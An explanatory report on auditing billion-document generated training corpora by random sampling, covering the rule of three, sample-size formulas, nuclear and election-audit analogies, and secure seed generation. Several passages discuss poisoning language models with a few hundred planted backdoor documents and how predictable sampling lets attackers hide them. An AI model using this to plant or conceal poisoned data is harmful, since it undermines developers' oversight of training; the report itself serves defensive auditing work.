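# Sampling Audits of Very Large Generated Training Corpora

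## Generated training corpora and the idea of checking them by sample

A generated corpus is a collection of documents that a language model wrote or rewrote for training other language models. The largest now contain a billion documents or more, too many for any group of people to read. Reviewers can instead read a random sample and infer what the rest contains, as financial auditors and factory inspectors have long done. Whether this works for training data depends on what the reviewers are looking for and how much of it a corpus must contain to change a model trained on that corpus.

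### Pretraining, fine-tuning, tokens and documents

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training software sets automatically. The software runs the model over a text, compares the predictions with what comes next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the true continuation becomes more probable. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of how it built a large corpus of web pages, uses "pretraining" to mean the first step of this process, which starts from random weights.

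After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request together with a good answer. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six openly released models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in an intermediate stage, and near the end fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. The fine-tuning data was about two per cent the size of the pretraining data, but still much too long for anyone to read.

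Models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens of English text are about 75 words according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, or 60 to 80 words according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

A document is one self-contained record in the corpus, such as a web page, a file of code, or a word problem with its solution. Training software joins short documents and splits long ones to fill sequences of a fixed length, so the model isn't trained on documents in quite the form a reader sees. But the document is still the unit that the generator (the model that does the writing) produces in one go and that a reviewer judges. Documents range from a few tokens to several thousand, so one per cent of the documents can be much more or much less than one per cent of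 the text.

### How a generator turns prompts and sources into a corpus

DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes two ways of generating a corpus. In the first, developers give a model little more than a topic and ask it to write from scratch. Cosmopedia, a corpus of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, was made this way. The drawback is that all the content comes from the model, so its gaps and factual errors carry over into the corpus. In the second, called rephrasing, developers give the model an existing document to rewrite in another form. A fairly small model can do this because the source supplies the facts, and rephrasing had become the usual method by 2025.

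FinePhrase, released in April 2026, is a useful example because its developers published the prompts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes four prompt templates, each a few sentences long with a gap for the source text. Each template is for a different kind of document: a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by one question about it, or a step-by-step tutorial. A program inserts a web page from the FineWeb corpus into the gap and stores the generator's output as a new document. One page about the Los Angeles architect Paul Revere Williams thus became four documents about him. The generator was SmolLM2, a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and the finished corpus holds 1.35 billion documents and 486 billion tokens. The developers did not filter for or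 against any topic, so the corpus covers whatever subjects the web pages covered.

The SYNTH corpus, described in *It's All Training* (2026), reuses a much smaller source far more heavily. It starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, cut into segments. A program randomly picks the type of question, its difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking, and a specially trained model writes a question about the segment to match. Another model writes the answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Each segment goes through this process about a hundred times, which produces almost 80 billion tokens in total. The corpus already contains instructions, reasoning and answers, and the developers trained their models on it without separate fine-tuning. It therefore serves as both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and there is no later round of training on chosen examples that could mask what the models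 learned from it.

Other efforts have been larger. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee Trinity, a family of models whose largest has 400 billion weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) breaks that down into roughly 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The K2 Team went further in November 2026 with about 10 trillion generated tokens. Developers usually mix such text with ordinary web pages. Niklaus and colleagues found that the mixture gave better models than generated text alone for all four of their formats.

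### Why people can only sample

One person reading full time, at 2,000 hours a year, would take about 12,800 years to read FinePhrase. At 75 words per 100 tokens, its 486 billion tokens are about 365 billion words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, reading the corpus would take 1.5 billion minutes, or 25.5 million hours.

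The estimate is rough. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, and with Google's range for words per token, one full-time reader could need from about 8,000 to 18,500 years. The rule of thumb probably fits tables and equations less well than prose. Even so, a thousand full-time readers would need about thirteen years to read a corpus that SmolLM2 produced in about six days of computing on a hundred chips. The text generated for Trinity would take a single reader over 200,000 years.

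A sample is another matter. The average FinePhrase document has 360 tokens, or about 270 words, and takes a little over a minute to read. Ten thousand of them come to about 190 hours, so one person could get through them in five weeks, or a team of ten in a few days. (This counts reading only. Checking a claim or arguing over a doubtful case would add to it.)

Software can scan far more text than people can. In each corpus they compared, Niklaus and colleagues searched 5 billion tokens for passages that also occur in the test questions used to grade models. But such a search finds only what somebody thought to describe beforehand. Human readers are useful because they might notice something nobody had thought to search for.

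### Three kinds of bad document

In this report, a bad document is one that the audit is meant to find because it is harmful, anomalous or planted. The definition has to leave a lot to whoever sets up the audit, because documents become bad in different ways. How they became bad affects how many to expect and where they are in the corpus.

Some are scattered mistakes by the generator. In the table document about Williams, the generator listed seven of his clients, then answered its own question with eight names, adding the entertainer Danny Thomas, who is not in the table. Nothing about the prompt made this mistake likely, and a small model makes mistakes like it now and then, anywhere. Such mistakes can be very common. When Niklaus and colleagues checked the equations in 10,000 word-problem documents from SmolLM2, only 57.3% were arithmetically correct. Scattered mistakes occur at some rate,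 so a corpus twice the size has about twice as many.

Systematic faults come from one prompt or setting and recur wherever the developers used it. The word-problem template requires a calculation even when the source page has nothing worth calculating. For the page about Williams, the generator gave the question of who he was as the "problem" and a short biography as the "solution". In the sample of 10,000, 23% of SmolLM2's word-problem documents contained no digits. If the same rate holds in FinePhrase and a quarter of its documents came from that template, about 78 million documents have this fault.

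Some systematic faults are visible only when documents are compared. Qwen 3, another generator that Niklaus and colleagues tried, began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same ten characters. Each output could look fine by itself, so a reviewer who judged them one at a time might well pass them all.

A corpus with these faults can still be useful. Qwen 3 was tidier than SmolLM2 and better at arithmetic, yet models trained on SmolLM2's documents scored higher on the researchers' tests, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety of the text. A developer who cares about test scores might reasonably decide that a botched word problem doesn't make a document bad, while one worried about medical misinformation would use a different standard. Reviewers need to define a bad document before they start, because otherwise a report that they found none means very little.

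Planting documents in training data to change the trained model's behaviour is known as poisoning. An attacker might publish a web page and hope that a rephrasing program picks it up, tamper with the generator, or slip files into the corpus after the generator has finished. Rewriting may remove whatever made a planted page harmful, or it may reproduce it in many documents. One page in FinePhrase's source yields four documents, and one segment in SYNTH's source yields about a hundred.

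Attackers who poison training data often aim to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase that ordinary users would never type.

Planted documents are unusual for an auditor because an attacker decides how many to make, so their number does not follow from the size of the corpus. If 200 are enough for the purpose, there may be 200 whether the corpus holds ten million documents or ten billion. Unlike a careless generator's mistakes, they also come from someone with a reason to make them look ordinary.

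### A billion documents, 250 of them bad

Suppose a developer has a generated corpus of one billion documents, somewhat smaller than FinePhrase, and 250 of them are bad. The figure of 250 comes from experiments in which about that many poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor. Reviewers draw 10,000 documents at random and read every one.

This corpus contains 250 bad documents. Their share of all documents is one in four million, or 0.000025%. At FinePhrase's average length, the 250 documents together would be shorter than many novels, and a person who knew which ones they were could read them all in under five hours. The reviewers do not know which ones they are, and they are reading one document in every 100,000.

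In the simplest case, every document has the same chance of being sampled, and reviewers recognise every bad document they read. Real audits can fall short on either point. If the reviewers read all 10,000 documents in their sample and accurately report that none are bad, the result is called a clean sample. What can the developer conclude from it about the 999,990,000 unread documents, and about a model trained on all one billion?

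## What a sample with no bad documents shows

If reviewers find nothing wrong in 10,000 random documents, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.03% on the share of bad documents in the whole corpus. This limit works well for mistakes that a generator makes at a steady rate. It is much less reassuring when the concern is a few hundred planted documents, because a corpus of a billion documents could contain 300,000 bad ones and still be within the limit.

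### The rule of three

If a share p of the corpus is bad, a random document is good with probability 1 − p, and n independent random documents are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a sample of 100 would be clean about 37% of the time, so a clean result would not be surprising. A sample of 1,000 would be clean only about once in 23,000 tries. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses this example to show that a share of 1% is no longer credible after 1,000 clean draws.

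To turn this into a limit, the auditor has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. The usual choice is one chance in twenty, so the auditor looks for the share at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. With any larger share, a clean sample would be less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an upper limit.

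For a sample of 10,000 documents, 3/n is 0.03%, and the exact solution of the equation is 0.02995%. The approximation is less accurate for very small samples. With 20 documents, it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 13.9%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for samples larger than 30, and any serious audit of a corpus will sample far more documents than that.

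The result can also be explained without logarithms. The product np is the number of bad documents that reviewers should expect in their sample, so a clean sample counts against any share at which they should have expected three or more. Aslam, Popa and Rivest give election officials the same rule in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, saying that if they test enough items to expect three bad ones, they will almost always see at least one.

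The rule's best-known early uses were in medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. By the rule, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. The doctors would have needed about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, at the same level of confidence, that the new agent was no worse.

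Eypasch and his fellow surgeons similarly complained that people in their profession were reporting series of operations with no deaths as if the risk were zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the 1983 result to tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful answers. If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, evaluators need 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

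### Stricter limits, and samples with one or two finds

An auditor who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the limit becomes 4.6/n, or 0.046% for a clean sample of 10,000. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, suggests rounding 4.6 up to 5 because a "Rule of Five" is easier to remember. *SignalCount* uses 90% confidence for its rare matches, which gives 2.3/n.

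Statistical software may give a different upper limit, about 3.7/n, because an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the sample has no bad documents, the interval starts at zero, and the true share can't be lower than that. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that such an interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. All of these limits are correct, but two auditors can read the same 10,000 documents and report 0.03% and 0.037%, so it helps if they say which calculation they used.

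The same reasoning works when the sample is not quite clean. If bad documents are rare and the sample is large, the number of them in the sample follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Write λ for the expected number, np. The chance of finding none is e^(−λ), the chance of finding exactly one is λe^(−λ), and the chance of finding exactly two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. After one find, the auditor looks for the λ at which one or fewer would turn up 5% of the time:

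e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7, so the limit with one bad document is 4.7/n. Adding the term for two bad documents and solving again gives 6.3/n. In a sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03% with no bad documents, 0.047% with one, and 0.063% with two.

One find therefore raises the limit by a little more than half. It changes the best single guess more, from zero to one in 10,000, or 100,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. That rate may be tolerable if the document is a botched word problem. If the document looks planted, the developer has learned that somebody tampered with the corpus, which probably matters more than the rate.

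Reviewers have to set the sample size before they start. A reader of John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, which explains the rule of three, asked about a book with an error on its first page and none on the next 300. He couldn't apply the rule to the 300 clean pages alone, because he would be choosing his sample after seeing where the error was. If he had planned to read 301 random pages, the right upper limit on the error rate would be 4.7/301, or about 1.6%, rather than 1%. Auditors who want to decide when to stop based on what they find need a different calculation, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for audits of software that flags machine-written text.

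### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how reliable the method is across many audits, but people easily mistake it for a probability about a particular corpus. Suppose a developer audits many corpora, reads 10,000 random documents from each, and declares the share of bad documents to be below 0.03% whenever the sample contains none. If a corpus's true share is 0.03% or more, the developer will wrongly declare it to be below 0.03% at most about 5% of the time.

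The method limits false declarations to 5% of all audits, but more than 5% of the declarations themselves can be false. If every corpus the developer audits has a share of 0.05%, about 0.7% of the samples will contain no bad documents, and every declaration based on those samples will be false. The method will still have gone wrong in only about 0.7% of the audits, which is well within the 5% limit.

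An auditor who wants to state the probability that a particular corpus lies below the limit must first assume how common bad documents were likely to be before sampling. In 1997, Jovanovic and Levy assumed that every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Winkler and colleagues recount that this assumption gives a limit of 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the earlier limit for any sizeable sample. Other starting assumptions can give quite different limits.

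The 0.03% figure is the top of a range, not an estimate of the share of bad documents. A clean sample of 10,000 is consistent with much of that range. If a billion-document corpus held 100,000 bad documents, the sample would be clean 37% of the time. If it held 10,000, the sample would be clean 90% of the time, and if it held none, the sample would always be clean. The audit makes shares above 0.03% hard to believe, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.03% to zero.

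People have also extended the rule to future samples. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the idea that after a clean sample, three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future one. If the true share is exactly 3/n, a second sample of the same size will contain three bad documents on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. A second team that finds four or five has therefore not necessarily shown that the first team made a mistake.

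All these figures still assume random draws and reviewers who miss nothing.

### From a share to a count

For the corpus of one billion documents with 250 bad ones, a clean sample of 10,000 is consistent with about 300,000 bad documents. That is 1,200 times the actual number, which is also the number an attacker needs if the experiments behind the figure of 250 are a guide.

The limit is loose because the sample had almost no chance of catching the planted documents. Each of the 250 had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sampled, so the chance of catching at least one was about 0.25%. About 399 of every 400 such audits would report a clean sample.

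The reviewers' clean sample is only 1.0025 times as likely if the corpus has no bad documents as it is if the 250 are there. A clean result is less useful for telling a bad situation from a better one when the harm is rarer, and Kaur finds the same pattern in tests of models. With 520 prompts, a run without harmful answers is nearly fourteen times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is decent evidence for the lower rate. The same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

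How many documents would the reviewers have to read to stand a good chance of catching at least one of the 250? Call the number of documents in the corpus N, the number in the sample n, and the number of bad ones K. The reviewers leave a fraction 1 − n/N of the corpus unread, so any particular bad document escapes with that probability. The chance that all K escape is about

(1 − n/N)^K

This is a slight overestimate. Once one bad document has escaped, it occupies one of the unread places, which leaves marginally fewer places for the others to hide in. For a large corpus the difference hardly matters. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the sample that will include at least one bad document 95% of the time:

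n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

Aslam and colleagues proved that this formula never gives too small a sample. They also showed that, at 95% confidence, the sample it gives is at most about three items larger than necessary, whatever the size of the collection. The following figures apply the formula to a corpus of one billion documents. Reading times assume one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

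| Bad documents in the corpus | Share of the corpus | Documents to read | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 3 million | 25 years |
| 250 | 0.000025% | 11.9 million | 99 years |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 259 million | 2,200 years |
| 1 | 0.0000001% | 950 million | 7,900 years |

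At the top of the table, one person can check in little more than a week whether a million documents in the corpus are bad. A small team could check for 10,000 bad documents in a few months.

The row for 250 is harder to judge. The reading would take one person 99 years, but a thousand people could do it in five weeks, and a company that spends heavily on training might be able to pay for that. Documents in FinePhrase take slightly more than a minute each to read, which would bring the total to about 113 years. Reviewers who read the full sample of 11.9 million documents should expect to find only about three of the 250 bad ones. Raising the confidence to 99% would mean reading 18.3 million. Such an audit is possible but very expensive, and an audit of 10,000 documents is not a substitute for it.

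At the bottom of the table, the rule of three gives a sample larger than the corpus: 3 billion documents to detect a single bad one among 1 billion. The rule treats the draws as independent, as if reviewers put each document back after reading it and might draw it again. In practice, nobody reads the same document twice on purpose, and the formula for a finite corpus accounts for this. It gives 950 million, because reviewers have to read 95% of the documents to have a 95% chance of catching a particular one, and they would have to read all of them to be certain that none are bad.

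### How nuclear inspectors use the same formula

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a similar problem. They visit plants that hold thousands of containers of uranium or plutonium and have to check that nobody has removed enough for a weapon. Measuring every container would take too long, so they measure a random sample.

The agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) describes the method. It starts with the goal amount, which is the amount of missing material that inspectors want to be able to detect. Dividing the goal amount by the amount in each container gives the number of containers that somebody would have to empty to obtain it. That number then goes into the formula above. In the manual's worked example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kilograms, so somebody would have to empty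 75 containers. For a 95% chance of selecting at least one of those 75, inspectors need to check 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 470 containers.

The manual calls this a "zero acceptance plan", in which the inspectors accept the plant's records only if they find no defects in the sample. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) describes the manual's formula as the usual first step in planning an inspection. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) compares the agency's sample sizes with exact ones and finds them never more than three items too large in any case relevant to safeguards. This agrees with what Aslam and colleagues had proved for elections.

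What makes the comparison useful is that the inspectors start from a count. They don't ask whether 1% of the containers are empty, because 1% has no special meaning for a bomb. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, define the agency's main measure of an inspection as the probability of identifying at least one defective item if somebody has diverted one "significant quantity" of material. (Their fuller version of the calculation also allows for instruments that fail to recognise a falsified item.)

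Election auditors reason the same way. They use the winner's margin to work out how many precincts a cheat would have had to corrupt to change the result, assuming that a cheat who wants to avoid detection will corrupt no more than necessary. In Rivest's example, corrupting 10 of 400 precincts would have been enough. The auditors need to recount 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10. The rule of three would have given 120.

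Somebody who wants to poison a training corpus also needs to get a certain number of documents into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) takes 250 documents as the target and estimates that an attacker could reach it by planting comments on between 100,000 and one million web pages. An auditor worried about this attacker should set K to 250 and calculate the sample size from that, as a nuclear inspector would.

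The same formula requires a much larger sample for the corpus than for the fuel plant. The 75 emptied items in the plant are one in every 160, so 470 measurements are enough, whereas the 250 planted documents in the corpus are one in every four million. The inspectors can use a smaller sample because nobody can make a bomb out of a few grams, so a thief would have to empty a larger share of the items.

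### The same sample in a larger corpus

The rule of three doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. If a random sample of 10,000 documents contains no bad ones, the rule gives the same upper limit on the share of bad documents for a corpus of a million as for one of ten billion. This is because each random draw is bad with probability p, the share of bad documents in the corpus, however large the corpus is. Aslam and colleagues compare it to well-mixed sand in which a fraction of the grains are black. A handful is equally likely to contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

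(Strictly speaking, a sample that makes up a large part of a small corpus gives a slightly better limit. Every good document that reviewers remove makes the next draw a little more likely to be bad, if there are bad ones left. As *SignalCount* notes, ignoring this errs on the safe side.)

A sample with no bad documents limits the proportion of bad documents in the corpus, so the number that could remain grows with the size of the corpus. One of Cook's readers was puzzled that you could learn as much about the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* from 200 pages as about a 400-page novel. Cook answered that the rule of three estimates the chance of a typo on a page, and that the expected number of typos in a book grows in proportion to its length. If 200 random pages contain no typos, the upper limit is 1.5% of pages for either work, which is 6 pages of the novel but would be 450 pages of a 30,000-page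 encyclopaedia.

A clean sample of 10,000 documents gives the following limits for corpora of different sizes. The last two columns assume that an attacker has planted 250 documents in each corpus.

| Documents in the corpus | Limit on the share | Limit on the count | Chance that the sample includes any of the 250 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03% | 300 | 92% | 12,000 |
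| 10 million | 0.03% | 3,000 | 22% | 119,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03% | 30,000 | 2.5% | 1.19 million |
| 1 billion | 0.03% | 300,000 | 0.25% | 11.9 million |
| 10 billion | 0.03% | 3 million | 0.025% | 119 million |

For a generator's own mistakes, the upper limit on the share of bad documents is the right measure, and a sample of 10,000 documents makes a strong audit. A mistake that occurs in one document out of a thousand will almost certainly appear several times in the sample. Growth in the corpus alone would be little reason to read more.

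The same audit is quite good at detecting planted documents in a corpus of a million documents, but close to useless in a corpus of a billion. The number of planted documents stays at 250, so their share of the corpus falls a thousandfold.

In the nuclear manual's example, the fuel plant holds 47,760 items of 5 kilograms each, besides the 12,000 items of 20 kilograms. A thief would have to empty 300 of the smaller items to collect 1,500 kilograms, and the inspectors need to check 475. There are about four times as many small items as large ones, but the sample is nearly the same size because a thief also needs four times as many items. If these 47,760 items weighed 20 kilograms each, a thief would need only 75, and the inspectors would have to check about 1,870. An auditor of training data faces this harder case if the number of documents an attacker needs stays fixed as the corpus grows.

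To keep the same limit on the number of bad documents as a corpus grows, reviewers must read a fixed fraction of it. If they read n of N documents, the chance of missing all K planted ones is (1 − n/N)^K, which for a given K depends only on the fraction read. Finding no bad documents in a 1% sample therefore limits their number to about 300, whether the corpus holds ten million documents or ten billion. Some American states require a recount of a fixed percentage of precincts, such as 1%, and Rivest objects that this percentage is adequate only if a cheat would have to corrupt at least 300 precincts. If a corpus of a billion documents contained 250 bad ones, reviewers taking a 1% sample would read 10 million documents and still miss all 250 about 8% of the time.

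## How the sample must be drawn

A clean sample of 10,000 documents supports the 0.03% limit only if every document the model trains on had a known chance of selection and nobody who could plant documents could predict which ones the reviewers would read. The chances of selection don't have to be equal, but equal chances keep the arithmetic simple.

Probability sampling gives every item a known chance above zero of being selected. Many researchers do not use it. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) reviewed 107 web security studies that had examined only some of the sites on a list, and found that 87 had taken the most popular sites. When Zhang and colleagues used this method to estimate what share of 500,000 listed sites had security faults, the typical error was 2.6 percentage points, about ten times that of a random sample. Taking more sites from the top of the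 list did not remove the bias.

The equivalent for a corpus is to read the first 10,000 documents in the first file, or whichever ones a viewing tool displays. Documents elsewhere have no chance of selection, so a clean result puts no limit on how many of them are bad. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a random sample to a hand-picked one didn't remove the hand-picked sample's error, so an auditor should calculate the limit from the random part alone.

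### Why attackers can't hide from a random draw

*On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) treats an election audit as a game. The attacker chooses some precincts to corrupt, the auditor chooses some to check, and the attacker wins if no precinct is in both groups. If the auditor chooses uniformly at random, the probability of catching the attacker depends only on how many precincts each of them chose, not on which ones the attacker picked.

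Someone who plants 250 documents in a corpus of a billion is in the same position. They can put the documents in one file or scatter them over a thousand. Wherever the documents are, a random sample of 10,000 still has a 0.25% chance of catching at least one. Those are poor odds for the auditor, but the attacker can't make them worse by moving documents around. (Planting fewer documents would make them worse, and so would writing documents that reviewers fail to recognise.)

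Rescorla describes random selection as the auditor's best strategy. Any other plan gives some documents a smaller chance of selection, and an attacker who learns of the plan can target those documents. A fixed sample is the extreme case. If a team always checks the first thousand documents of each day's output, an insider can add files in the afternoon with no risk that the team will check them.

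Even partial knowledge of how the sample will be drawn helps an attacker. Rescorla simulated auditors who pick a random starting point in a printed table of random digits and read forward from there. The attacker doesn't know the starting point but can look up which precinct numbers are rarest in the table and corrupt those precincts. With 1,000 precincts, 10 of them corrupted, and a table of 200,000 entries, a uniformly random sample would need 258 precincts for a 95% chance of detection and 368 for a 99% chance. Against this attacker, the auditors needed 340 and 540.

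### Numbers that nobody could predict

Election officials have worked out a procedure that auditors of training data could copy. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, stresses the order of the steps. Officials first number everything they might check and agree not to change the numbering. They wait until the results are final before generating a seed, a short random number that a program expands into a long series of numbers to select the sample. Anyone who can still alter results once the seed exists can work out which items will be checked and cheat on the others.

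For a corpus, this means the developer freezes the files before anyone generates the seed. The developer can prove that the files stayed frozen by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different string, so an outside party who receives the strings before the seed is generated can detect any later substitution. The developer must then train the model on the frozen files, because documents added after the draw had no chance of being selected.

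The seed has to be secret only until the freeze. Publishing it afterward lets outsiders repeat the draw. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which people rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed. State employees in Georgia did the same in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the county's full seed, so observers who have the list of ballots can work out which ones the auditors should examine.

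To guard against loaded dice and sleight of hand, Calandrino and colleagues suggest that several people roll dice in private and bring their results in sealed envelopes, which officials open together and combine into one seed. One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable. The envelopes prevent anyone from seeing the other numbers first and choosing their own to steer the draw. A developer could ask its own staff and an outside auditor to contribute in this way. By contrast, a seed such as 42 in a script that the whole data team can read gives no protection against that team.

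The program that expands the seed also needs care. Stark and Ottoboni (2018), in *Random Sampling*, describe a simple method they learned from Ronald Rivest. The program joins the seed to a counter, applies a cryptographic hash function, and reads the output as a large number. It then raises the counter by one and repeats. To turn each output into a document number, it takes enough binary digits to count to the end of the list (30 for a billion documents) and discards any result past the end.

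Common software has used a cruder method, which multiplies a random fraction by the length of the list and rounds down. Stark and Ottoboni report that in version 3.5.1 of the statistics program R, this method gave about 40% even numbers and 60% odd ones for a list of 1.7 billion items, so an even-numbered item had two-thirds the chance of an odd-numbered one. FinePhrase, with 1.35 billion documents, is not much smaller than that list. The problem can be worse for longer lists, because a 32-bit random number has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a program uses one such number per draw, more than half the documents in a corpus of ten billion have no chance of being selected.

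A developer may want to collect the sample while the generator is still running, before anyone knows how many documents there will be. Stark and Ottoboni mention reservoir sampling for this. The program keeps the first 10,000 documents. When a later document, number i, arrives, the program keeps it with probability 10,000/i and, if it does, discards a random one of those it already holds. At the end, every document has had the same chance of being in the sample. But an insider who can see the reservoir knows which earlier documents are no longer in it and could replace those, so it is safer to draw the sample after the freeze.

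### The sampling list

The program draws documents from a sampling list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. If the list doesn't match the corpus being audited, even a perfectly random draw gives reliable results only for the documents on the list.

Zhang and colleagues measured how large this error can be. Using data from September and October 2025, they compared the rate of security faults in random samples from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, with the rate in 24.8 million web hosts from Common Crawl, a much broader archive. The samples described Tranco accurately but underestimated the share of faulty hosts in Common Crawl by about 30%, and larger samples did not close the gap.

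No single correction would have worked either, because one kind of fault was more common among the Common Crawl hosts (16.43%, compared with 0.44% of the Tranco sites), while another was more common among the Tranco sites (24%, compared with 15% of the Common Crawl hosts).

Each stage of producing a generated corpus leaves a different list of documents, and reviewers could confuse these lists. The generator writes documents, a filter rejects some, a deduplication program deletes copies and near-copies, and the developer mixes what remains with other text, perhaps repeating the best parts. The generator's raw output may be easiest to sample because it is available first.

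Suppose auditors draw 10,000 documents from a raw corpus of two billion and find no bad ones. The upper limit on the share of bad documents is 0.03%, or 600,000 documents. A filter then removes half the corpus. If everything it removes is good, all 600,000 could be among the remaining billion. The limit on the count still holds, because a filter can't add documents, but the limit on the share doubles to 0.06%. Deduplication can also raise the share of bad documents, since it deletes repetitive text and leaves planted documents that an attacker has deliberately worded differently from one another.

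Leaving out part of the training data is a more serious mistake. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models on web documents in which a generator had inserted short reflections about values. Two of the three data streams contained web documents with and without reflections. The third contained 60,000 "canary" documents, some marked with backdoor triggers, for planned experiments on poisoning and on how models take up beliefs. The researchers dropped the experiments, but the paper discloses that the canaries stayed in the training mix.

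The canary stream was 0.01% of the mix. An auditor who sampled only the stream with generated reflections would never have found it, however many documents they read. A random sample of 10,000 training sequences from all three streams would have had about a two in three chance of including at least one canary.

Minder and colleagues also checked the classifier that had scored their web documents for harmfulness. They drew both audit samples from documents that scored 3 or more out of 5. As they point out, these samples show how often the classifier raised false alarms, but not how many harmful documents it scored below 3, because those documents could not be selected.

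The safest list to sample from is the set of files that the training program will load, after every other step. Even this list can mislead in unusual cases. For one of their comparison models, Minder and colleagues left harmful documents in the training sequences but set the program not to adjust the weights to predict them. An auditor who sampled those sequences would have found harmful documents that the model was not learning to write.

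### Documents, tokens and repeats

A program can give every document the same chance of being selected, or it can pick a random token and give the reviewer the document that contains it. With the second method, a document's chance of selection is proportional to its length. In FinePhrase, where the average document has 360 tokens, one with 3,600 tokens would be ten times as likely as the average one to reach a reviewer, and one with 36 tokens only a tenth as likely. This matters because Niklaus and colleagues found SmolLM2 outputs ranging from 4 to 4,000 tokens.

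If reviewers sample documents with equal probability and find no bad ones, they can put an upper bound on the share of documents that are bad. Sampling by token instead bounds the share of the text that lies in bad documents. Either can be the right measure for a generator's own mistakes. Equal probability per document is usually better against an attacker, because an attacker who knew that reviewers sampled by token would write short documents, which are less likely to be drawn.

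A third option is to sample training sequences. Minder and colleagues packed ordinary web documents together into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, but put each document with a reflection in its own sequence and filled the remaining space with padding. Documents with reflections were about 10% of all documents and 11% of the text, but took up 19% of the sequences. An auditor who drew sequences at random would therefore see these documents nearly twice as often as one who drew documents at random.

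Repetition in the training data also affects how the sample must be drawn. Niklaus and colleagues repeated documents when their prompts produced too little text for an experiment. Minder and colleagues trained one of their models on every reflection twice. Developers can also repeat part of a corpus because they consider it especially good.

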